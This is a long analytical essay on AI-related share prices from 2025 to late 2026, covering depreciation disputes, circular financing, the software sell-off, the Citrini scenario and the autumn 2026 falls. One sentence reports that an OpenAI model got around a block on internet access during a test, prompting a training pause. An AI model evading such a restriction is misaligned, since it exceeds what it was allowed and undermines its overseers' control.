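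Burry estimated that large technology companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, inflating profits by 26.9% at Oracle and 20.8% at Meta. Roytburg (2025), in *The ‘Big Short’ investor betting $1 billion against the AI bubble*, checked Meta's filings and found a change in the direction Burry described. Meta had depreciated servers over four to five years until 2024, and in January 2025 it moved some of them to 5.5 years. That lowers the yearly charge by 9% for equipment previously on a five-year schedule and by 27% for equipment on a four-year one. Most of Burry's estimate therefore seems to depend on his belief that chips lose value much sooner than even the old schedules assumed. His numbers also varied, since IBTimes UK's *Michael Burry Reveals 'Sinister' Accounting Tricks of Mag 7 Firms* gives up to 62% for Oracle.

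*The Economist*, cited by Roytburg, had made a more moderate calculation in September. Using a three-year life for the servers of Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle would reduce their combined yearly pre-tax profits by $26 billion, or about 8%. A two-year life would double the reduction.

Burry called the practice a fraud, which seems too strong. The companies publish the useful lives they assume, and The Deep Dive's *Michael Burry Flags Big Tech’s Depreciation Tweaks Could Overstate Earnings* traces the changes through their filings. Investors who doubt a six-year life can recalculate the profits. Share prices would be too high only if investors accepted the companies' assumption and it turned out to be wrong.

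How long chips can earn money was uncertain. Richard Jarc, an analyst at Uncovered Alpha, estimated one or two years because Nvidia now releases new chips every year. Customers were still paying for three-year-old H100s, but he attributed this to AI companies using investors' money to sell computing below cost.

How long the chips last could decide whether AI data centres are a good investment or a disastrous one. The venture capital firm Accel expected about $4 trillion of spending on them over five years. To recover that money, the data centres would have to bring in about $670 billion a year after running costs if everything in them lasted six years, and $1.3 trillion if everything lasted three. The true requirement is lower in both cases because buildings and power equipment outlast chips.

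### Suppliers that fund their customers

Sceptics also worried about circular financing, in which a supplier invests in a customer that uses the money to buy the supplier's products. OpenAI, which was not yet profitable, had recently made large deals with Oracle, SoftBank and Nvidia. The BBC reported that some analysts had doubts about $1.4 trillion worth of agreements involving the company.

Suppose a chip company invests $10 billion in a laboratory, which spends it all on chips that cost $3 billion to make. The chip company reports $10 billion of sales and $7 billion of profit, but it has $3 billion less cash and a stake in the laboratory. If that stake is worth $10 billion, the profit is real. If the laboratory fails, the chip company has lost only the $3 billion it spent making the chips, but its shareholders could lose far more. If they had expected the $7 billion to recur every year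 and valued it at 20 times earnings, $140 billion of market value would disappear.

Such deals make sales a poor measure of demand until the laboratory's own customers pay enough to cover the cost of the chips. They also concentrate risk, because the supplier's sales and the value of its investments would fall together. They do not prove a bubble, since many manufacturers lend money to their customers.

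Investors already distinguished between ways of paying for data centres. Fortune (2025) reported that Oracle's shares lost 30% in a month because investors disliked its plan to borrow more, largely for AI chips.

### The report that 95% of companies get nothing

Whether outside customers will eventually pay depends on how useful AI is to ordinary businesses. This is why a report from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), attracted so much attention in August. Its headline finding was that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI.

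The research came from Project NANDA, a group at MIT that develops ways for AI agents to work together. The group interviewed representatives of 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four conferences and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects. Fortune (2025) first reported 150 interviews and a survey of 350 employees, but published the correct figures a day later.

The 95% figure is the share of organisations studied that had not successfully put a task-specific AI tool into use, whether bought or made in-house. Of all the organisations, 60% had evaluated such a tool, 20% had run a pilot and 5% had put one into use successfully. A quarter of those that ran a pilot therefore succeeded, so the 95% is not a failure rate for pilots. Most of the 95% never ran one. For general chatbots such as ChatGPT, 50% had run a pilot and 40% had succeeded, a success rate of four in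 five among those that ran a pilot.

The report also defines success in two ways. In the main text, a tool succeeds if users or executives say it caused a marked and lasting improvement in productivity or profit. In the appendix, it succeeds if the company uses it beyond the pilot stage and has measurable targets for it, with returns assessed six months later. Neither definition requires the "rapid revenue acceleration" that Fortune's first account mentioned.

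The numbers are uncertain. If the percentages refer to the 52 organisations interviewed, 5% is two or three companies. Challapally and colleagues also report that tools developed with outside partners reached deployment about 67% of the time and internal ones about 33%, which is hard to reconcile with an overall success rate of 25%. They call their figures only "directionally accurate" and warn that six months may be too short. In their conclusion, they also recommend the kind of agent technology that their project develops.

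The most useful finding may be that employees at more than 90% of the companies regularly used personal AI tools for work, while only 40% of the companies had bought an official subscription. This suggests that in early 2025 custom corporate software was disappointing but general chatbots were already useful. That was bad news for start-ups selling specialised tools, but much less so for OpenAI or its suppliers.

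### Investors who feared a bubble and stayed in

Professional investors shared many of the sceptics' doubts. In early November, Bank of America surveyed 172 fund managers who controlled $475 billion. Asianet Newsable reports that 45% named an AI bubble as the biggest risk, up from a third in October, and that 53% thought AI shares were already in one.

Asianet Newsable also claims that a majority thought companies were investing too much. The actual result, as reported by the Taiwanese news site Anue, was a net 20%, the highest since the data began in 2005. A net figure is the share who said "too much" minus the share who said "too little", so 35% and 15% would give a net 20% without a majority.

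The managers were not pessimistic about the technology. When asked about good news for 2026, 43% put productivity gains from AI first, and 54% said that owning the seven largest American technology companies was the most crowded trade in the market. Bank of America's own semiconductor analysts argued that month that the AI trade was less crowded than critics claimed, because investors were growing more sceptical.

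Fund managers can believe that shares are overpriced and still hold them. Clients compare a fund's returns with the market's, so a manager who sells two years before a crash may lose clients before being proved right. This is another limit to arbitrage, and it means a widely shared belief in a bubble does not necessarily bring prices down.

### High prices without optimism or error

A high price can also be fair when nobody knows how well a new technology will do. The economists Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi developed this argument to explain why share prices often rise and then fall during technological revolutions.

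A simple valuation formula shows the first half of the argument. If a company will pay a dividend of $1 per share next year, the dividend grows at a rate g forever, and investors discount at a rate r, a share is worth 1/(r − g) dollars. If r is 10% and g is 4%, that is $16.70. Suppose instead that growth is equally likely to be 0% or 8%. The average is still 4%, but the share is worth $10 in the first case and $50 in the second, so its fair price is $30. Uncertainty raises the price by 80% because the faster growth adds more value than the slower growth removes.

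If investors later learn that growth will be exactly 4%, which is the average they expected, the price falls from $30 to $16.70 and they lose 44% of their money.

The second half concerns risk. When only a few businesses use a technology, its failure would hurt only its owners, and investors can protect themselves by holding many other shares. Once the whole economy depends on it, investors cannot diversify the risk away, so they demand a higher return. If the technology's success raises the discount rate in the example to 12%, the price falls again, to $12.50. In Pástor and Veronesi's model, the rise and fall look like a bubble afterwards, but investors could not have predicted the fall.

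The argument applies better to young companies with short records, such as the start-ups that worried Bezos, than to Microsoft or Alphabet, which investors have had decades to study.

Investors may also buy AI shares as insurance against losing their income to AI, as in Chen's model. When the singularity arrives in that model, AI companies' dividends rise to 3.2 times their previous level, and other companies' dividends rise to 1.2 times. The investing household consumes a quarter less, so it values each extra dollar about 3.2 times as highly as before. An AI share that used to pay a $1 dividend therefore pays one worth as much to the household as about $10 was before, compared with less than $4 for other shares.

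The premium on AI shares depends on how likely investors think a singularity is. At a yearly probability of 0.1%, AI shares would trade at 10.4 times their dividends and other shares at 9.8 times. At 0.5% the multiples would be 15.5 and 11.1, and at 1% they would be 26.5 and 13.3. If a fifth of singularities caused extinction, the AI multiple at 1% would be about 1.7 times the multiple for other shares instead of double, because investors who died could not benefit from the insurance AI shares provide.

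These results depend on the assumption that the household strongly dislikes falls in consumption. Chen sets γ at 4, whereas the calculations for the interest-rate test used 1 or 2. With γ at 2, the household would value the extra dollar only about 1.8 times as highly, so the insurance motive would be weaker. There is also little evidence that the motive affects actual prices. Chen notes that the Nasdaq, which contains many AI companies, has risen about 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015, but acknowledges that faster profit growth explains part of this.

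A later fall in prices would not show which explanation was right, because a bubble can burst, uncertainty can resolve badly and people can come to fear less for their jobs. Other evidence is more useful:

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Bubble | Prices exceed what any plausible profits could justify, or buyers admit that they are counting on resale |
| Uncertainty | The premium is largest for young companies and shrinks as their results come in |
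| Insurance | AI shares rise on news that threatens wages, and people with exposed jobs are keen buyers |

In November 2025 the survey was mild evidence of a bubble, because many managers apparently held shares they thought were overpriced. But they may have held them to track the index rather than to resell them at a higher price, and nobody could yet rule out profits large enough to justify the prices.

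### What happened after the warnings

Most of the warnings gave no date, which makes them hard to test. One exception came from the culture critic Ted Gioia, who published an article on 30 October 2025 announcing that the bubble had just burst. In early 2026 he pointed out that Nvidia had reached its record high the day before the article appeared.

The date was accurate for the next three months. In mid-December the S&P 500 fell for four days in a row, and the Nasdaq 100 ended more than 5% below its recent peak. Morgan's *U.S. stocks drop a fourth day* reports that Oracle's shares fell after news that the investor Blue Owl Capital would not back a $10 billion data centre in Michigan. The news supported the sceptics who had worried about financing.

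But Gioia's word "burst" was much too strong. At its late January 2026 share price, Nvidia was worth about $4.6 trillion, roughly 8% less than its $5 trillion value in October. He had also written a more tentative article about a market top, published in August, nearly three months before Nvidia's peak. By his own account, spending was still accelerating, with Meta planning to invest $125 billion in 2026, up from $72 billion in 2025.

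AI progress did not slow down either. Laboratories released three major models between 12 and 18 November, and METR later found an acceleration at Anthropic that began in October, the month Gioia declared the bubble over. Nvidia's revenue was still growing quickly six months after his article, though part of it came from the borrowing and circular deals that worried the sceptics.

Burry's argument will take longer to judge, because it concerns profits up to 2028 and the resale value of chips that companies were still installing. Ali Ghodsi, who runs the data company Databricks, told Fortune (2025) in December that he expected the situation to be "much, much, much worse" in 12 months, and those 12 months had not ended by November 2026. A long delay between such a warning and a crash is normal. Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the US Federal Reserve, spoke of "irrational exuberance" in 1996,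 and the crash came in 2000.

Founders of AI companies were still calling valuations stretched at a conference in Qatar in early 2026, according to FOX Business' *AI leaders argue software will adapt — not die — but valuations are stretched*. But that same week, investors were selling shares in software companies because they feared AI would be good enough to hurt those companies' business.

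## The fall in software shares in early 2026

On Friday 30 January 2026, Anthropic released 11 plug-ins for Claude Cowork, an AI agent for office work (an agent carries out several steps of a task on its own). The legal plug-in reviewed contracts, tracked compliance and sorted non-disclosure agreements, according to Goodman's *How legal tech and Anthropic are responding to the SaaSpocalypse*. Others covered sales, marketing and data analysis.

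The following Tuesday, investors sold shares in companies that charge for such work. Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, fell more than 15%, according to *Why a new AI tool hammered some software stocks this week* (Zahn, 2026). *Anthropic's new AI tools deepen selloff in data analytics and software stocks* (Reuters, 2026) reports falls for the online legal service LegalZoom (19.7%), the legal information providers RELX (14%) and Wolters Kluwer (about 13%), and the financial data company FactSet (10.5%).

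Some of these shares had been falling for a year. Thomson Reuters had lost about 22% in 2025, and RELX had almost halved since its peak in February 2025. The plug-ins gave investors specific products to fear. Morningstar's *Thomson Reuters Shares Slide After Anthropic Unveils AI Tool Targeting Legal-Workflow Business* explains that they threatened Thomson Reuters' legal database less than its tools for automating legal work, which the company was counting on for growth.

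Nvidia also fell that day, by 2.8%, even though investors who had only raised their estimate of what AI could do should have expected more demand for chips. Investors may have been more certain about which companies would lose from AI agents than about which would gain, and Anthropic, the most obvious winner, was not yet publicly traded.

On 20 February Anthropic introduced a tool that finds and patches security flaws, and cybersecurity shares fell. Three days later it said that its coding agent could modernise programs written in COBOL, an old language used mainly on IBM computers. IBM's shares fell 13%, their largest one-day fall since 2000.

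An index of US software and services companies lost more than 26% between late January and its low in April, according to CNA's *US software stocks scale fresh 2026 highs as AI disruption worries fade* (2026). Hargreaves Lansdown's *What happened to software stocks after the AI-driven “SaaSpocalypse”?* (2026) calculates that the average software share in the S&P 500 fell 27% from the end of 2025 to 10 April, while the S&P 500 was down only 7% at its worst. Software companies' profits had held up, but investors were lowering their estimates of what the companies might earn years later.

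### Why a small risk removes so much value

Many software companies charge a subscription for each user. AI could reduce this income if customers replace the product with an AI agent or a version they build themselves, or if they keep it but employ fewer people and so pay for fewer users. Jonathan McMullan, an analyst at Schroders, told Reuters that investors had long paid a "visibility premium" for software companies because their income was predictable, and that AI was eroding it.

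Suppose a software company will pay its shareholders $1 billion next year, and the payments grow by 5% a year. At a discount rate of 9%, it is worth 1/(0.09 − 0.05) = $25 billion. More than four-fifths of that value comes from payments after the fifth year. Now suppose that each year there is a probability h that AI replaces the product and the payments stop for good. The value in billions of dollars becomes

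value = (1 − h) / (0.09 − 0.05 + 1.05h).

| Yearly chance of replacement | Chance within ten years | Value ($ billion) | Fall in value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 25.0 | – |
| 1% | 10% | 19.6 | 22% |
| 2% | 18% | 16.1 | 36% |
| 5% | 40% | 10.3 | 59% |

A yearly chance of about 1.3%, or 13% over ten years, is enough to produce the 27% fall in the average software share. Shares could therefore have fallen this far even if investors did not believe the insiders who said that AI would soon do most office work, as long as they no longer treated the possibility as negligible.

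The damage is greater for growing companies, because more of their value lies in the distant future. If the payments in the example did not grow, a 2% yearly risk would cut the company's value by 20% instead of 36%.

Fear of slower growth could have caused the same fall. If investors ruled out replacement but expected the payments to grow by 3.5% a year instead of 5%, the company would also lose 27% of its value.

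### The Citrini essay

On Sunday 22 February, Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026). It is a fictional memo from June 2028, when US unemployment has reached 10.2% and the S&P 500 has fallen 38% from its October 2026 high. Citrini called it "a scenario, not a prediction".

In the scenario, AI works so well that the economy suffers. Corporate buyers win large discounts by threatening to build their own software. Software companies respond by laying off staff and spending the savings on AI. Employers elsewhere do the same, and the people they lay off spend less. Companies then sell less and cut more jobs to protect their profits. Eventually, former office workers struggle to repay their mortgages, and software companies default on their loans.

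A slump would normally reduce investment and so slow the spread of AI. Citrini argues that AI would keep spreading because companies would fund it by spending less on staff. In its example, a company cuts its spending on staff from $100 million to $70 million and raises its spending on AI from $5 million to $20 million. Its total spending falls by $15 million even though its spending on AI quadruples.

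Citrini calls the result "Ghost GDP", meaning output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates through the economy. Halperin rejected this in his Mercatus Center interview, because whatever a country produces is also somebody's income, and "the income has to go somewhere". The trading firm Citadel Securities similarly argued that demand would collapse only if wages vanished and the owners of AI spent none of their gains (Lichtenberg 2026, *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*).

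That condition is stricter than necessary. Suppose $1 trillion a year moves from workers who spend 90% of it to owners who spend half. Consumption falls by $400 billion, and unless investment rises by the same amount, output and employment fall too. The income identity still holds, but at a lower level of income. However, central banks can encourage investment by cutting interest rates, and in 2026 they had plenty of room to do so. David Beckworth, who interviewed Halperin, recalled that the economist Alex Imas had tested Citrini's story in several formal models and found that it needed extreme assumptions.

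Citadel also doubted that the change could happen so quickly. Replacing office workers on this scale would take far more computing power, and the extra demand would raise the price of computing until people were cheaper for some tasks. This argument is good for the next year or two but weaker over a decade, given how quickly the cost of running a model of given ability has fallen.

The technology analyst Paul Kedrosky cited the "Engels' pause" as a precedent for a milder version of the scenario. During this period of early British industrialisation, output per person grew but wages stagnated. A repeat would be bad for workers, but companies would keep the gains as profit, so the precedent does not support Citrini's forecast of a stock-market crash.

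### What moved prices on 23 February

On the Monday after Citrini published the essay, the S&P 500 fell by more than 1%. Shares in DoorDash, American Express and the investment firms KKR and Blackstone, all named in the essay, each fell by at least 6%, according to The Edge Singapore. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that the fall might be the first market dip caused partly by a self-published work of fiction.

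Halperin thought the episode showed how far ahead investors look, since the average dollar of a share's value arrives 10 or 20 years from now. But the essay was mostly speculation, and an efficient market should barely react to a story that any investor could have imagined. As in the DeepSeek sell-off, some investors may have paid attention to a known risk only when it became a popular topic.

Other news makes the essay's effect hard to isolate. Anthropic published its COBOL post the same day, and the investor Nassim Taleb warned of bankruptcies among software companies. Oninvest's *A new wave of soft-apocalypse and fears over duties* (2026) reports that investors were also trying to assess changes to US tariffs. Tariffs could explain much of the fall in the index, and the COBOL post explains the fall in IBM's shares. Neither is a good reason for a food-delivery company's shares to fall 6%,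 so the essay probably moved some prices.

*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) is an event study intended to measure how news about AI agents affects different companies. It covers eight companies that maintain or modernise old computer systems, including IBM and Accenture, and 16 banks, insurers and payment companies that may depend on such systems. The comparison group was Microsoft, Amazon, ServiceNow, Salesforce, Adobe, Intuit and Snowflake. Gong estimated how each company's shares normally moved with the average of this group, and counted any departure from that pattern as an abnormal return. The table shows the average abnormal return from the day before each event to the day after.

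| Event | Companies that maintain old systems | Financial companies |
|---|---|---|
| 27 January: Anthropic webinar on using its coding agent in IT services | −2.2% | −1.0% |
| 24 February: press coverage of the COBOL post and IBM's fall | −6.4% | −2.6% |
| 5 March: Anthropic research on AI and jobs | 0.0% | −3.1% |

The February result is the largest, but most of the fall happened on 23 February, the day before the event, when the Citrini essay and the tariff news were also affecting prices. When Gong starts the count on 24 February, the first group's loss shrinks from 6.4% to 0.9%. The financial group includes American Express and Capital One, which the essay names. IBM's 13% drop accounts for roughly 1.6 points of the average loss in its group of eight.

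The comparison group is also a problem because investors were selling shares in several of its companies for fear of AI. The study can show that companies like IBM did worse than other technology companies, but not how much AI news lowered either group's share prices. It also leaves out the release of the Cowork plug-ins, which preceded some of the largest falls of the period. Gong's description of the exercise as illustrative seems right.

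### Revenue, prices and adoption by autumn

Software shares began to recover in late June as companies reported good results. CNA reports that analysts' forecast for the sector's profit growth in 2026 rose from 13.8% at the end of March to 20.6% in early October. By then the software index was up 5% for the year, and several analysts told CNA that investors had greatly exaggerated the threat from AI.

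Valuations suggest that investors were still worried. Hargreaves Lansdown found that the average software share had recovered about 94% of its loss by October. But the median company's price had dropped from 26.6 times its forecast yearly profit at the start of the year to 16.8 times, slightly below its level at the April low. The recovery in share prices came largely from higher profit forecasts. In the example above, a drop in valuation of that size corresponds to a yearly replacement risk of about 2%. Higher interest rates could explain part of the drop, since bond yields had also risen.

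The recovery was also uneven. Cybersecurity shares had gained 66%, because companies need to protect the AI agents they install, while makers of design tools still traded at much lower multiples than in January.

ServiceNow, which sells software for running office processes, shows how nervous investors remained. On 28 October, ServiceNow (2026) reported that its subscription revenue had grown by 21% in a year, and its contracted revenue for the next 12 months by 20.5%. It also raised its target for yearly AI contracts to $1.7 billion, from $1 billion at the start of the year. The next day its shares fell by a record 27% (Schneider, Köhler and colleagues, 2026, *US-Softwarekonzern ServiceNow belastet*). The previous record was a fall of about 18% in April.

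Citrini had imagined a similar fall, in which ServiceNow's shares drop 18% in October 2026 after growth in new contracts slows from 23% to 14% and the company lays off 15% of its staff. The real shares fell further on much milder news. Asianet Newsable's *NOW Stock Declines Double Digits After Hours On Earnings Miss* (2026) attributes the disappointing profit largely to ServiceNow's purchase of the security company Armis. ServiceNow also expected growth in contracted revenue to slow to 18.5%. Its finance chief attributed this partly to customers renewing early, which hardly suggests that they are leaving for AI. However, finanzen.at's *ServiceNow Guides to Slower Backlog Growth* (2026) notes that the company does not disclose how much of its growth came from acquisitions, so its existing business may have been growing more slowly than the headline figures suggest.

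Professional analysts also struggled to tell which companies were safe. In May, Bank of America's analysts had recommended ServiceNow because it was "too entrenched" in large companies to challenge, according to The Spokesman-Review's *US software stocks rebound, seeking to loosen AI’s grip*. They thought AI had permanently damaged Salesforce's business. But Salesforce's good results helped the sector recover over the summer, and ServiceNow had the record fall.

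By late November, software shares were level with chip shares for the year, according to a Financial Times article republished by Al Bayan. In early October, chip shares had been more than 80 percentage points ahead.

American companies were adopting AI gradually. On the Census Bureau's broader question about AI use, the share of firms using it rose from 18% in November 2025 to 22% in July 2026. At that pace, half of firms would use AI by early 2031. This supports Citadel's view that adoption takes time, but the figure is a poor guide to how much software AI is replacing, because it counts a firm that occasionally consults a chatbot the same as one that has cancelled all its software. The large companies that buy most business software may also be more likely than average to use AI.

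Investors who sold because they expected software revenue to collapse in 2026 were wrong, but one good year is almost no evidence against a small yearly risk of replacement. A 2% risk, for example, leaves a 98% chance that nothing happens in the first year, so investors who sold because of such a risk may have been right. Brian Mulberry, a strategist at Zacks Investment Management, told CNA that the real test could come in the second half of 2027, when new data centres may provide enough computing power to make AI coding a bigger threat to software companies.

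## The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026

In autumn 2026, insiders reported rapid progress and several asked for it to slow. AI shares kept rising for a few weeks and then fell steeply. The Nasdaq Composite, an index weighted towards technology companies, closed at a record on 6 October. On 5 November, two days after the US midterm elections, it lost 5.5%. The narrower Nasdaq 100 lost 6.4%, or about $2.5 trillion, and the Philadelphia semiconductor index lost 12%.

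### Calls for a slowdown

On Saturday 12 September, Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay urging AI companies to increase the capabilities of their most powerful models more slowly. Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, supported him, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia Shares Slide 3.15% as Industry Calls to Slow AI Development*. Altman also said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it needed to focus on safety.

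On Monday, investors sold shares in the companies that supply data centres. Two large funds that hold chip shares closed 4.4% and 5.3% lower, according to Asianet Newsable's *S&P 500, Nasdaq, Dow Drop On Chipmaker Weakness, Treasury Yield Pressure*, while the S&P 500 lost only 0.5%. The companies that buy the chips mostly did better. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* that Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta each rose between 1% and 2% that morning, though Amazon fell.

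Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that if progress slowed, the hyperscalers could stop building and collect the returns on what they already owned. Suppose a cloud company takes in $150 billion a year from its operations and spends $140 billion on capex, leaving $10 billion. If it halves its capex, it keeps $80 billion, while its suppliers lose half their orders from it.

Other news also worried investors that day. Oil was above $100 a barrel, inflation had picked up, and traders expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates that week. These pressures help explain why the whole market fell, but not why Alphabet rose while Intel dropped more than 5%. The calls for a slowdown explain that difference much better.

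Investors seem to have taken Amodei's message mainly as a sign that software companies would have more time to adapt. Reuters' *Nasdaq drags on Wall St as AI slowdown fears hammer Nvidia, chipmakers* (2026) reports that ServiceNow, Adobe and Workday each rose by more than 3% in early trading. If investors had mainly concluded that AI was about to become much more powerful, these shares should have fallen, as they did in February.

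Investors still thought a slowdown was unlikely. If a binding slowdown would cost chip companies 40% of their value, a 5% fall implies that investors raised its probability by only about 12 percentage points. They had good reasons for doubt. China called the warnings "fearmongering" and President Trump played down the risks, according to Mint's *US market crash*. Luria pointed out that no laboratory had announced a halt to training. By 7 October, the Nasdaq Composite was 5% above its close on the day of the sell-off.

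OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models in late September, after one of them got around a block on internet access during a test. On Monday 28 September, the first trading day after the news spread, the Nasdaq 100 fell 1.1%. dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/Aktien New York Schluss* (2026) lists the pause as one cause, alongside rising oil prices and bond yields. Several chip shares fell sharply, but Nvidia rose 1.7%, helped by a report that China might let its companies buy Nvidia's newest chips. Nvidia's shares therefore did better after the pause than after an essay asking for a slowdown, although the news about China makes the comparison uneven.

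Two other warnings had no clear effect on prices. In September, the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio joined Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and others in a paper about the speed of AI progress. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. dpa-AFX's account of that day's trading mentions neither. *Stocks Fall on Fog of War and Fear of AI* (Dittman, 2026) also blames the war between the US and Iran, so even a larger fall would have been hard to attribute to the laboratories.

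### From the October record to the November sell-off

The first setback after the record came on 8 October, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's run rate (its recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was $20 billion lower than the company had signalled. NDTV Profit's *Wall Street Highlights* puts the new figure at roughly $50 billion, compared with the nearly $70 billion some outlets had reported in September. The semiconductor index fell 3.4% that day. Oracle, which builds data centres for OpenAI, fell 5.5%, according to The Business Times' *US stocks* (2026).

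The news is another possible reason for OpenAI to delay its listing, since a company with revenue below investors' expectations may prefer to wait. Altman's stated reason could still be sincere.

By early October 2026, chip shares had risen by more than 80% since the start of the year. By mid-November they had fallen 27% from that level, which left them roughly 30% up for the year.

The largest one-day loss followed the Democratic Party's sweeping victory in the midterms, which made investors fear that the new Congress and newly elected state politicians would restrict data-centre construction. The Korea Times' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* reports that technology shares fell on both Wednesday 4 November and Thursday 5 November. The hyperscalers' shares held up on Wednesday but fell on Thursday. Investors presumably knew the main election results by Wednesday,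 so the election alone does not easily explain why Thursday was so bad.

### Expected limits on building

Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that possible pauses in construction put about 30% of the US data-centre capacity expected to open in 2028 at risk, but they did not predict that all of it would be lost.

A delay of one year would hardly justify a 12% fall in chip shares. If a company is worth 20 times its yearly profit, losing 30% of one year's profit reduces its value by about 1.5%, while a permanent 30% cut in profits reduces it by 30%. For construction limits alone to explain the 12% fall, investors would have to see about a 40% chance of the permanent cut. That seems high, especially as chip companies also sell to data centres outside the United States, so investors probably had other worries too.

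If governments restrict new data centres, existing ones should become more valuable, because customers will compete for limited capacity. That could benefit CoreWeave, which already rents out a great deal of computing power, yet its shares fell 12% during the day. Shares in Amazon and Alphabet, which also own many data centres, fell only 2% to 2.5%. CoreWeave may have fallen further because it needs to keep borrowing to grow, whereas Amazon and Alphabet have large profits from other businesses.

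Opposition to data centres is also largely separate from news about what AI can do. Bruce Zaro of Granite Wealth Management told Reuters that people objected to having data centres nearby and to the strain on electricity and water supplies. People could have the same objections even if AI models were disappointing.

Construction limits could eventually slow AI progress, because laboratories need computing power for research as well as for customers. But the UBS estimate concerns capacity due in 2028, and Lifland forecast in November that the superhuman AI researcher would arrive in 2027. So even if investors were right about the limits, that would be a weak reason to doubt the most aggressive forecasts.

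### Neocloud debt and interest rates

Debt magnifies the effect on shareholders of any change in the value of a company's assets. Suppose a neocloud owns data centres worth $10 billion and owes $8 billion, so its shareholders' stake is worth $2 billion. If the data centres lose 10% of their value, the stake falls to $1 billion, a loss of 50%. Shares in CoreWeave and Nebius, another neocloud, lost at least half their value between 6 October and 5 November.

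The price of insurance against default shows more directly how worried lenders are. The buyer of a credit default swap pays a yearly fee, known as the spread, and the seller covers the loss if the borrower defaults. At a spread of 600 basis points, for example, insuring $10 million of bonds costs $600,000 a year. If lenders would recover 40% of their money after a default, the seller stands to lose $6 million. The fee covers the seller's expected loss if the chance of default is 10% a year, or about 41% over five years. Sellers also charge for bearing the risk, so the chance of default that investors expect is usually lower than this.

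CoreWeave's five-year spread reached a record on 5 November. Shareholders might sell just because they expect slower growth, but a higher spread suggests that investors also saw a greater risk that the company would fail to repay its debts. However much computing power its customers wanted, CoreWeave could still default if its loans came due when nobody would refinance them.

Higher interest rates made this risk worse. In September the Federal Reserve raised its rate for the first time since July 2023. On 8 October, 10-year and 30-year Treasury yields reached their highest levels in decades before easing to 5.23% and 5.60%, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nasdaq 100 Ends Lower As Report Of Weaker-Than-Expected OpenAI Revenue Drags Chipmakers*. Each additional percentage point of interest costs the neocloud in the example $80 million a year.

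But rates explain why these companies were vulnerable better than they explain when their shares fell. Yields were already high when the Nasdaq set its record, and the ten-year yield was slightly lower on 1 December, at 5.05%, than on 8 October. AI companies' borrowing may have contributed to the high rates. The day before the OpenAI revenue report, the Wall Street Journal reported that Broadcom was arranging $50 billion of financing for OpenAI.

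### The resignation at Nvidia

On 12 November, Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after reports about his private life that raised national-security questions in Washington. Nvidia's shares fell more than 12% in early trading, a loss of about $500 billion, but were down only 5% by early afternoon, according to the L.A. Times article *Nvidia shares tumble after Jensen Huang resigns as CEO* (2026).

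Shares in Nvidia's rivals AMD and Broadcom rose 2% and 5% that morning, as The Korea Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in big blow to AI boom* (2026) reports. The rivals should have fallen too if investors had become more pessimistic about AI or about demand for chips, so this part of Nvidia's fall carried almost no information about AI progress. Michael Feldman, a portfolio manager at ClearBridge Investments, thought that Nvidia's technical plans were safe for several years and that the risk was in carrying them out without Huang.

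His departure could have had wider effects, because Nvidia had invested heavily in cloud companies and laboratories that buy its chips. Doubts about such circular financing also contributed to the November fall, according to *Wall Street ends higher as bruised AI trade steadies* (The Business Times, 2026).

Nvidia's board reinstated Huang 11 days later, after Trump contacted it, and the shares had a historic one-day rally. On 1 December they were still about 34% below their October record. The leadership crisis may have done some lasting damage, since Congress was still investigating, but most of the remaining loss probably had other causes. New US export controls may be one, although Nvidia's finance chief said they would not disrupt its growth plans.

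### Fund managers and chip orders

Bank of America surveyed fund managers between 6 and 12 November, and 169 of them, managing $461 billion, answered its questions about global markets. The proportion of managers with more in technology shares than their benchmark index exceeded the proportion with less by 12 percentage points, down from 37 points in October. CNA reports that this was the largest monthly fall since June 2006.

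In Bank of America's survey, a record net 38% of respondents said that companies were investing too much, up from a net 20% a year earlier. Globes reports that 52% expected at least one hyperscaler to announce a capex cut within six months, up from 30% in October. Michael Hartnett, the bank's strategist who runs the survey, wrote that "Euphoria on boom & AI" was over.

The managers worried more about debt than in the 2025 survey. The proportion naming an AI bubble as the biggest risk had fallen from 45% to 34%, but another 31% now named a credit event at a hyperscaler, such as a default. Only 3% expected a recession.

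The survey began the day after the sell-off and ended on the day Huang resigned. The answers are therefore good evidence of how the fall affected professional investors, but not independent evidence that the fall was justified. On balance, the managers still held more technology shares than their benchmarks, so they had reduced their bets on AI without abandoning them.

Chip orders gave little sign of a slowdown. Zoller (2026) reports in *Tech-Aktien* that Nvidia's revenue was about $115.8 billion in the three months to 25 October, more than twice as much as a year earlier. That quarter ended before the election, so Nvidia's forecast for the following quarter, published after the sell-off, is better evidence of how customers responded to the result. The company expected revenue of $130 billion, even without any sales of data-centre processors to China.

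Goldman Sachs forecast that the hyperscalers would raise their capex by 58% in 2027, to about $1.4 trillion. This forecast and the survey's could both be right, because the survey asked about a cut at any one company. If five companies spent equal amounts and one cut its capex by 10%, total capex would still rise by 58% if the other four raised theirs by 75%. But such large increases would be surprising if a main rival had just decided that it was overspending.

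Goldman also expected the net boost from this spending to turn negative in 2028. Chip shares can fall on that expectation even while sales are at a record. If capex rises from about $890 billion to $1.4 trillion and then stays there, suppliers get one year of rapid growth and then none. Investors looking ahead to 2028 could reasonably have sold in November 2026, even if they accepted Goldman's forecast for 2027.

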